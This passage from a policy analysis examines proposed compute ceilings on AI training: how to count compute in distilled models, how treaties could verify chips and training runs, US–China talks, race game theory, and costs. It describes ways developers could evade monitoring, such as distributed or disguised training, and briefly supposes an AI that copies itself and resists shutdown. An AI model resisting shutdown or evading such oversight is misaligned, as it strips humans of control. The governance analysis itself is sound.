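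The most thorough fix is to count all the compute that contributed to a model, whoever performed it. Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025), which accompany his essay, define a "compute causal graph" for this purpose. For any output of a model, the graph contains every computation that could have changed that output by having a different result. A model's training compute is everything in its graph, including the preparation of its data. If another model wrote some of the data, the graph also includes that model's training, and the same rule applies to any earlier models that contributed to it. The tracing stops wherever a person significantly changed the material.

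A similar informal proposal would forbid systems above a certain graph size by default and count every computation since September 2021. A developer could avoid the count by starting the model from random numbers and using only data that provably existed before that date, but the model would then contain no information about later events.

Suppose a developer faces a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and uses 5 × 10^23 to train a student model on the output of a teacher that took 5 × 10^24 to train. This is realistic, because anyone can download gpt-oss-120B, which took about as much compute as this teacher. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes a trillion tokens of private training data for the student, generating that data takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter.

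| Rule | What counts | Is the student legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the student's training | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's method | 7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's method, if the teacher wrote ten drafts for each one kept | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Ceiling lowered tenfold for students | 5 × 10^23, against a limit of 10^23 | No |
| Aguirre's definition | 5.7 × 10^24 | No |

Aguirre's definition gives the most sensible result here, because the student model gets much of its ability from a teacher model well above the ceiling. MIRI's agreement could also block the student without counting the teacher's compute, because inspectors would have to approve a training run of this size and could reject the method.

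Aguirre's definition ignores how much the student learned from the teacher. If the teacher had written a single page of the training data, all 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its compute would still count toward the student's total. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is close to Aguirre's own ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so a developer that trained on any of its output would have only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP left. AI systems now write a great deal of the text on the web. Developers might therefore exceed the ceiling by collecting recent web pages for training, unless they could show that a person had edited the AI-written pages enough that the AI's compute no longer counted.

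A fairer rule would count a share of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but nobody knows how to calculate that share. According to Erben and colleagues, even if researchers could measure how much a teacher had improved a student, they would have no reliable way to convert the improvement into FLOP. A simple alternative would be to ignore teachers that supplied less than, say, 1% of the data. A developer could then avoid the rule by using 200 teachers for 0.5% of the data each, though it would have trouble finding that many good ones.

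Developers would also have to trace which earlier models contributed to each new one. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that its creators made with 17 models. Many of those were closed models whose owners had never disclosed their compute, so a developer that uses the dataset can't calculate the total. An inspector would struggle even to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it.

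Aguirre's definition leaves out trial models that people reject, and the Commission's leaves out experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them. Both exclusions depend on human judgement, but AI systems can now choose experiments and interpret the results. If an AI picked the best of 50 trial models, Aguirre's definition would arguably count all 50, but it would count only the chosen one if an engineer picked it. A company could therefore lower its official compute by having an employee approve each decision, without changing the model.

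If a downloadable model's developer is anonymous or has disappeared, nobody can trace the models whose outputs it was trained on or add up its compute. Regulators would have to decide whether to presume that such a model is below the ceiling. If they did, anyone could make an illegal model usable by removing its records and publishing it under a false name. Presuming that it is above the ceiling would close this loophole, but would also forbid developers from building on the many harmless open models that have no published compute figure.

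## Whether a ceiling could be enforced across borders

A developer who can't comply with a ceiling could break it in secret or move to a country without one. Governments that signed a treaty would therefore have to prove to one another that nobody on their territory was training a forbidden model. To do that, they would need to locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what all of them are being used for. MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed plan for this, which is designed for countries that don't trust each other.

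### Finding the chips that already exist

Each member country would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the hardware limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

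Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

A high ceiling is therefore easier to enforce. A site with 1,000 H100s might escape notice and could break MIRI's ceiling in about a month, but it would need about 80 years to reach Aguirre's. Even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months, and a site that big is very hard to miss.

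To find smaller clusters, governments would search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their clusters. These methods work well if a government wants to find the chips, but it might be hiding some itself. The agreement therefore allows short-notice visits to suspected sites, called challenge inspections, and offers whistleblowers protection and rewards.

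Military sites raise the same problem as secret research programmes. Barnett points out that even an honest country might have to let rivals inside these sites to prove it had declared all its chips. Satellite images, electricity data and supply records might provide some of the evidence.

### Following new chips

Inspectors could track new chips more easily because few factories can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

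Members could normally buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter because a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could supply itself for much longer than the few years that chips stay useful.

China is already developing its own supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, poses a diplomatic problem because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

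Smuggling weakens any register, since smuggled chips often leave no formal record. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that it accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips, several times as many as a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP would need.

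These cases involve American export controls, which China has no reason to help enforce. If China had signed a treaty, its own police and customs officers would also look for smuggled chips. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of how many chips may already be missing than of how many would go missing under such a treaty.

### Telling training from inference

MIRI's agreement would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish inference from training. The main physical difference is that chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters during training but communicate much less during inference. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore let a site run models but make it hard to train large ones.

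Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras and measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what each chip had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from serving customers, because the model spends much of that training generating answers. Slow cables protect better against a new pre-training run than against further training of an existing model.

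Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs, including ten secret training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the secret runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 500 innocent jobs, so only around 2% of its alarms would be real. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when an operator tries to disguise the training.

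### Which mechanisms exist

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms that proposals for governing compute rely on. The table lists some of the most important ones.

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Lets officials see the chips and records | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Show who rented which chips, and for how long | Usable now |
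| Power monitoring | Reveals large computing sites | Usable now, but can't identify AI training alone |
| Chip registry | Follows each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location checks | Time a chip's replies to servers in known places | Near-term |
| On-chip meter | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Lets inspectors replay parts of a run to check the developer's account | Needs research |
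| Off-switch | Disables a chip unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Lets a large run start only with several parties' digital signatures | Speculative |

The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they would be weak against an owner determined to cheat. Location checks are much closer to use. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is near a particular server. Setting up and maintaining such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, by one estimate.

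Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP after five and a half years would achieve what takes about 4 × 10^26 today. A government that waited for the hardware would have to set a much lower ceiling, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on inspectors at first. Scher and colleagues expect this, though they are optimistic that engineers could add secure monitoring to existing chips within one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

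Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building the limit into chips. Under their "Compute Pause Button", a chip would stop after a set number of operations, or would need a licence that expired unless renewed. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially changes to hardware, aren't ready.

A government that controlled the licences in such a system could also shut down another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. Ansari also thinks it is unrealistic to demand hardware that no state can tamper with. A more achievable standard is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, much as seals on nuclear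 material do.

### Training spread over many sites

Inspection is easiest when a developer trains a model in one large building, but companies increasingly use several, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this distributed training from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the work. Distributed training can make a project harder to detect. With fully decentralised training, which nobody had achieved when the paper was written, there would also be no obvious person to order to stop.

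*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could secretly exceed MIRI's ceiling with $1.6 million of hardware, the EU's threshold with $31 million and California's with $3.8 billion. These estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and the resulting models would often be considerably worse than models trained with the same compute in one place. Even so, they suggest that a low ceiling would be cheap to break, while breaking a high one would take purchases large enough for financial investigators to notice.

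Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommends four main countermeasures. The first is a registry of chips with location checks. The second is to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether its owner must register it. The others are challenge inspections and payments to whistleblowers. The payments would be useful because an operation spread over many places needs more staff, any of whom might report it. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training.

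Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would be an extreme burden on everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic because it would be too easy to evade. Rahman rates none of the measures as highly effective against a state. A registry or an inspection might be moderately effective, but whistleblowers in one country can do little about a secret government project in another. Spies and other conventional intelligence would have to make up for these weaknesses.

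Kryś and colleagues think compute remains important despite this, because spreading a run over several sites doesn't reduce the amount of work. Companies with the most chips would still have a large advantage, and export controls would still matter.

### How governments could lose the option

In a 2026 paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

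| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; violators face no credible penalty; AI companies gain political influence; someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; training spreads over many sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change for the worse |
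| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute, or gains far more from inference; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases an AI that can keep itself running |

All five developments in the last row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and can't reliably take back. Barnett considers political obstacles more reversible, because leaders who became frightened enough could accept inspections they had previously refused. The ratings are his judgements, and he acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

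He therefore wants governments to take cheaper steps now. They would require tamper-resistant location tracking in new chips, encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund research into monitoring, and make companies report what their models can do. None of these steps would commit a government to a ceiling, and someone who preferred triggers could support most of them, since regulators need reliable information about training in either case.

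### Why a trained model is harder to contain

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The TasteVal results suggest that some current models may already meet the second condition. Training a catastrophically dangerous model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Once one existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, as well as the few large sites that could train another.

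A company could delete every copy of the model and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during normal training, because they spread the model over many chips and regularly save versions in case something fails. Even tamper-proof training records wouldn't be enough, because someone with access to the hardware might extract the parameters without leaving a trace in the records.

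If someone published a model's parameters, containing it could become practically impossible. Even a trillion-parameter model can fit on an unregistered cluster if its parameters are stored at 8 bits each. The worst case is an AI that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses using electromagnetic pulses against electronics on the ground or shutting down the global internet, but even those measures might fail.

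Kryś and colleagues note that one copy of an open model can run on a small cluster, but running it at scale still takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that are usually in large data centres. Governments might therefore be able to prevent a criminal from running a million copies, even if they couldn't prevent the first. That would help against threats that require many copies, such as mass fraud, but not much if a single copy could design a biological weapon.

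### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A worldwide ceiling would need both the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026. At the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* called these steps useful but reported no major breakthroughs.

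The governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is less close to MIRI's concerns than its name suggests.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Washington was also strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

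These agreements cover incidents and weapons and fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres, but they could be a first step. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building measures, and Barnett suggests that the two countries exchange the locations of their large data centres and information about what their models can do.

### China's incentives

Some treaty proposals assume that China's institutions work like those of a Western democracy. *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that are independent of politics and can shut down projects or dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and may not enforce the rules against an AI company that a senior official wants to succeed.

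Local governments have reasons to protect such companies, which bring investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A treaty might therefore work better if it relied on Beijing's authority and outside verification than if it required an independent regulator. One model is China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Party-controlled agencies.

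This objection is less damaging to MIRI's agreement, which would put American inspectors at Chinese training sites and give Beijing a veto over the rules. China's growing chip industry is a problem for both plans. The threat of being cut off from foreign chips gives China a reason to keep to a treaty, but that threat will be much weaker once China can make enough of its own.

The United States has a similar incentive to refuse, because it would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and hope that both countries will fear superintelligence enough to agree anyway. If one of them broke the agreement, the other could respond with sanctions and eventually try to disrupt its AI project. Barnett says this might require military force in extreme cases. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear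 powers.

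## What a ceiling would cost, and who would pay

Governments that could enforce a ceiling would still have to decide whether its benefits justified its drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, or get them later. Investors would lose money they had committed to bigger models, countries that stopped building such models might fall behind those that continued, and companies would have to pay for paperwork and inspections. The size of these drawbacks depends heavily on whether the ceiling is above or below existing models.

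### Benefits forgone or delayed

A ceiling above today's largest models costs nothing until a developer wants to exceed it. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is now so close to the largest known training run that the costs would start almost at once. Progress would continue, but more slowly. If compute for the leading models grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a ceiling and threefold a year once developers reach one. Over two years, that is 225-fold growth compared with ninefold.

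A ceiling below today's models takes effect immediately and causes greater losses. Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using the models they already have, but wouldn't get better general-purpose ones for a long time. Because the agreement also restricts further training, the models' knowledge would gradually go out of date, although software that searches for recent documents would help. Miotti's treaty would cause the greatest losses, since users would also lose every existing model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

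Nobody can yet measure the benefits lost to a long halt, but they could be very large. Suppose a ten-year halt holds economic growth at 2% a year. If AI would otherwise have raised growth to 2.5%, incomes at the end of the halt would be about 5% lower than without it. If AI would have raised growth to 10%, they would be 53% lower. Economists' disagreements about the cost of a ceiling are therefore mostly about how much AI would raise growth without one.

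### Money already committed

A ceiling would also reduce the value of data centres that companies have built, or promised to pay for, expecting to train larger models.

A ceiling on training would destroy only part of this value, because the same data centres can earn money by running finished models. Companies could also cancel some of what they haven't yet built. If a company had committed $100 billion and a ceiling cut the value of everything it was buying by a fifth, it would lose $20 billion. The true fraction is unknown, but it would be small for a high ceiling and much larger for a low one, since many of these data centres make financial sense only if customers keep getting better models.

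Lenders could share the losses. If a company had borrowed to build a data centre and planned to repay the loan from sales of better models, a sudden ceiling that stopped it from making those models might leave it unable to repay. Mediocre products could have the same effect on one company, but a ceiling would affect every large developer at once. The more those developers had borrowed by then, the greater the financial damage would be.

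Governments could reduce the cost to companies by letting them keep their revenue. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests several ways to slow AI down without capping the size of any model. In one, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would need extensive access to check this, partly because a company could otherwise pay a customer to generate training data for it.

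### The lead over China

More recent measurements mostly support Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

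Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). A lead that small in scores can still take months to make up, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the other figures.

If the United States stopped advancing, China might take longer to catch up than the current gap suggests. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the United States. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency. The more of China's progress that efficiency explains, the closer the catch-up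 time would be to MIRI's figure of six months.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could use its lead over China to slow down for up to a year, improve its safety research and security, and speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Better security might even widen the lead, since a company that races to build a very powerful model today could have it stolen soon afterwards. But this plan needs a rule that the government can lift quickly, so a treaty designed to last for decades doesn't fit it well.

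Others think any slowdown would be too risky for the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes that view but lists its prominent supporters, including a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024.

### The race as a game

Game theory can show why two countries might both break a ceiling that both would like to have. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple model in which each country either stops or continues. If both continue, they have an equal chance of building superintelligence first. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the system escapes control, which is a disaster for both.

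To put numbers on it, suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and catastrophe is worth −90. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a country that continues alone can expect

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5.

The table gives the American payoff first in each cell and the Chinese payoff second.

| 5% chance of catastrophe | China stops | China continues |
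|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US continues** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The United States does better by continuing whether China stops (5 rather than 0) or continues (−4.5 rather than −14). The same is true for China, so both continue and get −4.5, although both would prefer that they both stop and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to stop is worthless unless breaking it brings a penalty.

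With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the game changes.

| 20% chance of catastrophe | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US continues** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If China stops, the United States now wants to stop too, since even winning the race isn't worth the danger. It would continue only if it expected China to continue. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The change happens when the chance of catastrophe reaches

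value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of catastrophe) = 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 10%.

The harm of losing to the other country affects how much each side must trust the other, though it doesn't appear in this formula. In the second table, the United States should stop if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that China will. If the chance of catastrophe were 11%, the United States would need to be about 90% sure that China would stop. A government that takes the danger more seriously can therefore accept weaker inspections.

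*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own country's democracy. Winning would therefore be worth much less than supporters of a race suppose.

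The weak point in both arguments is that they depend on what leaders believe. A president who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% is playing the first game, whatever researchers think. Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government could knowingly take the risk. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, building first looks safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that fear of coming second makes rivals undervalue the option to wait.

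Companies face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more they put into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt them just as much.

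In their model, giving each company more resources can make the race safer when there are only a few companies, because they have room to work on safety as well as speed (UChicago Harris, 2026). Taking compute away from them could therefore make the race more dangerous. This is a stronger objection to a freeze on data centres than to a ceiling on training runs, because a ceiling would leave companies free to use their remaining chips for safety research.

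### The cost of complying

Filling in forms and hosting inspectors would be cheap for a very large company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A company that spent $5 million on audits for a $500 million model would add 1% to the model's cost.

A low ceiling could burden small developers much more heavily. MIRI puts the price of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 would cost about $10,000. The coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor runs of that size or larger. If the application cost $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, it would cost five times as much as the training, and many university projects would not happen. Aguirre's licensing rules would start at 10^25 FLOP and spare nearly all of these projects.

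Inspections can also expose secrets. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and parameters, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A leak of the parameters could cost a company far more than the audit. Governments have the same worry. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military weaknesses. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce this risk by keeping large training sites separate from the computers their armed forces use.

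### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

If a forbidden model would earn a company an extra $1 billion and the company has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter it. If the chance is 80%, the fine only has to exceed $1.25 billion. Governments can therefore make a weak fine more effective by tracking chips or paying whistleblowers, which makes violators more likely to be caught.

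The table applies the formula to four laws and bills, assuming a 50% chance of punishment. It assumes a company with $100 billion in annual turnover for the EU and a company worth $500 billion for the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Gain it could outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | About $180 million for a year's violation, at the minimum rate |
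| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| Sanders–Casar bill | "Corporate death penalty", and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | $250 billion, before counting prison |

These penalties are for different offences. SB 53 mostly punishes companies for failing to publish or report something. Writing a safety report may cost less than $500,000, so the fine could well persuade a company to write one. But the same fine for exceeding a ceiling would add very little to the price of a training run.

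The minimum fine in S. 2938 would also be too low to keep a very profitable model off the market. A model that makes $1 billion a year in profit earns about $2.7 million a day, so its owner could refuse the government's tests, pay $1 million a day and still make a profit. A court could impose a larger fine, because the bill sets no maximum. The EU's fine rises with a company's revenue, so it is a more serious threat to a large company such as Google than to a start-up with little revenue.

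A fine's deterrent effect is limited, because a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $20 million in the bank loses the same amount whether the fine is $20 million or $20 billion. If its founders believe that superintelligence would be worth trillions, they may be willing to risk the whole company to build it. And if superintelligence caused human extinction, as MIRI fears, nobody could collect the fine.

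Prison is a more effective threat to people in that position, since they can't pass the punishment on to shareholders. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But severe penalties also frighten people away from lawful work when the offence is unclear, so they suit a numerical ceiling, which an engineer can check in advance, better than the bill's vague ban on "precursor" traits. Governments would still need to find and stop the most dangerous training runs before they finished.

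### Who would gain

A ceiling below today's models would protect the companies whose models already exceed it. Under MIRI's agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models that no newcomer would be allowed to match. Their models would become more valuable, as taxi licences do when a city stops issuing them.

Open models would limit this advantage. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI. A new company could offer one of those instead of training its own. But under the agreement a four-month lead could last as long as the ceiling did, whereas in an ordinary market the leader has to keep working to hold it. Miotti's treaty avoids this unfairness by outlawing the old models too, but everyone who uses them would lose access.

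The opposing argument is that a ceiling would free smaller firms from a spending race they can't win. At MIRI's prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while computing gets 1.3 times cheaper, matching them would cost nearly $4 billion a year later and $15 billion the year after that. With a ceiling, the largest permitted run would get cheaper over time, so more companies could afford one. They would then compete on data, methods and products instead of fundraising.

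This argument works quite well for Aguirre's ceiling, although it would benefit only companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. MIRI's ceiling would lower the price to something a start-up could afford, but the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. A small company's best hope against a rich competitor is usually a clever idea, which it might not be allowed to use.

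Large AI companies might support a ceiling for the sake of safety or to protect themselves from newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues point out that a company can sincerely want common rules, because they let it spend more on safety without falling behind. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would make the same public statements. One clue to a company's motive would be whether it also supported rules for its own existing models.

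Outside the industry, people whose jobs AI threatens would have more time to adjust, but patients would wait longer for any treatment that AI might have helped to find. Chip makers would sell fewer chips. Countries that refused to join MIRI's agreement would lose access to new chips, even if they had never trained a large model.

### Weighing the costs against extinction

Supporters of a ceiling accept that it would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several for their proposed agreement, including lost benefits from AI, loss of the American lead in AI, and harm to industry and financial markets. They argue that these losses are finite and mostly recoverable, while extinction is neither, so even a 10% chance of it is too high.

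*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies ordinary cost-benefit methods to this. It starts with the value of around $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. By that standard, a policy that cost everyone 5% of an $85,000 income for 20 years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.85 percentage points.

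Jones uses a rough formula for how much to spend on reducing the risk. It multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of a life in years of consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

So even if a 1% increase in spending lowered the risk by only a hundredth of 1%, it could be right to spend about 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives 15.8% of GDP with Jones's preferred assumptions and an average of more than 8% across many simulations. These estimates put no value on future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that society spends far too little on reducing existential risk.

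These results support spending on safety more directly than they support a ceiling. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A government persuaded by the argument could put 2% of GDP into safety research and let training continue. Supporters of a ceiling must also show that the research would fail without extra time, as MIRI believes.

Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could halve that number, each year of waiting would mean 30 million more deaths. Removing a 10% chance of AI killing 8 billion people would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost in 27 years of delay. If the ceiling only reduced the chance from 10% to 7%, the break-even point would be eight years. Counting years of life instead of lives would justify a longer halt, because most people who die in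 a normal year are old, and counting future generations would justify a much longer one. Even so, the calculation counts against a plan that might last for decades. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI greatly increased growth and reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction.

The comparison also depends on how much a ceiling would reduce the risk, but supporters often quote the total risk instead. Some danger would remain from smaller training runs, secret projects and better methods. A ceiling could also add new dangers. The AI Futures Project warns that chips would pile up during an international halt, so progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres, but they consider this a smaller threat to freedom than letting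 a handful of people control a superintelligence.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. The AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance of an AI takeover in its example of full-speed development, while surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for extremely bad outcomes. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% can accept the method and still reject a ceiling.

### Economic models of a slowdown

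Economists have begun to study the options between a permanent ceiling and unrestricted development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator who must control a company that may know more than the regulator about the dangers and suffer less from the harm. Both learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits.

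They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap does no harm, because it leaves itself room to stop if bad news comes. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon such a policy later. This supports a ceiling that can move, as Aguirre's and MIRI's could, over one that stays fixed whatever researchers discover. But the model has only one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes that the cap works.

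*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds the rival as a deadline. Its model caps the monthly risk of catastrophe rather than compute. A company divides its chips between serving customers, research into more capable models and safety research. Using the AI Futures Project's guesses, Gan assumes that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The company can take up to 12 months longer without losing its lead, so it has 30 months in total.

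Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The company would have to halve the danger 5.8 times:

57 ≈ 2^5.8.

Even with every chip working on safety, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so all the halvings together take at least about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could stay under the ceiling and still meet the deadline.

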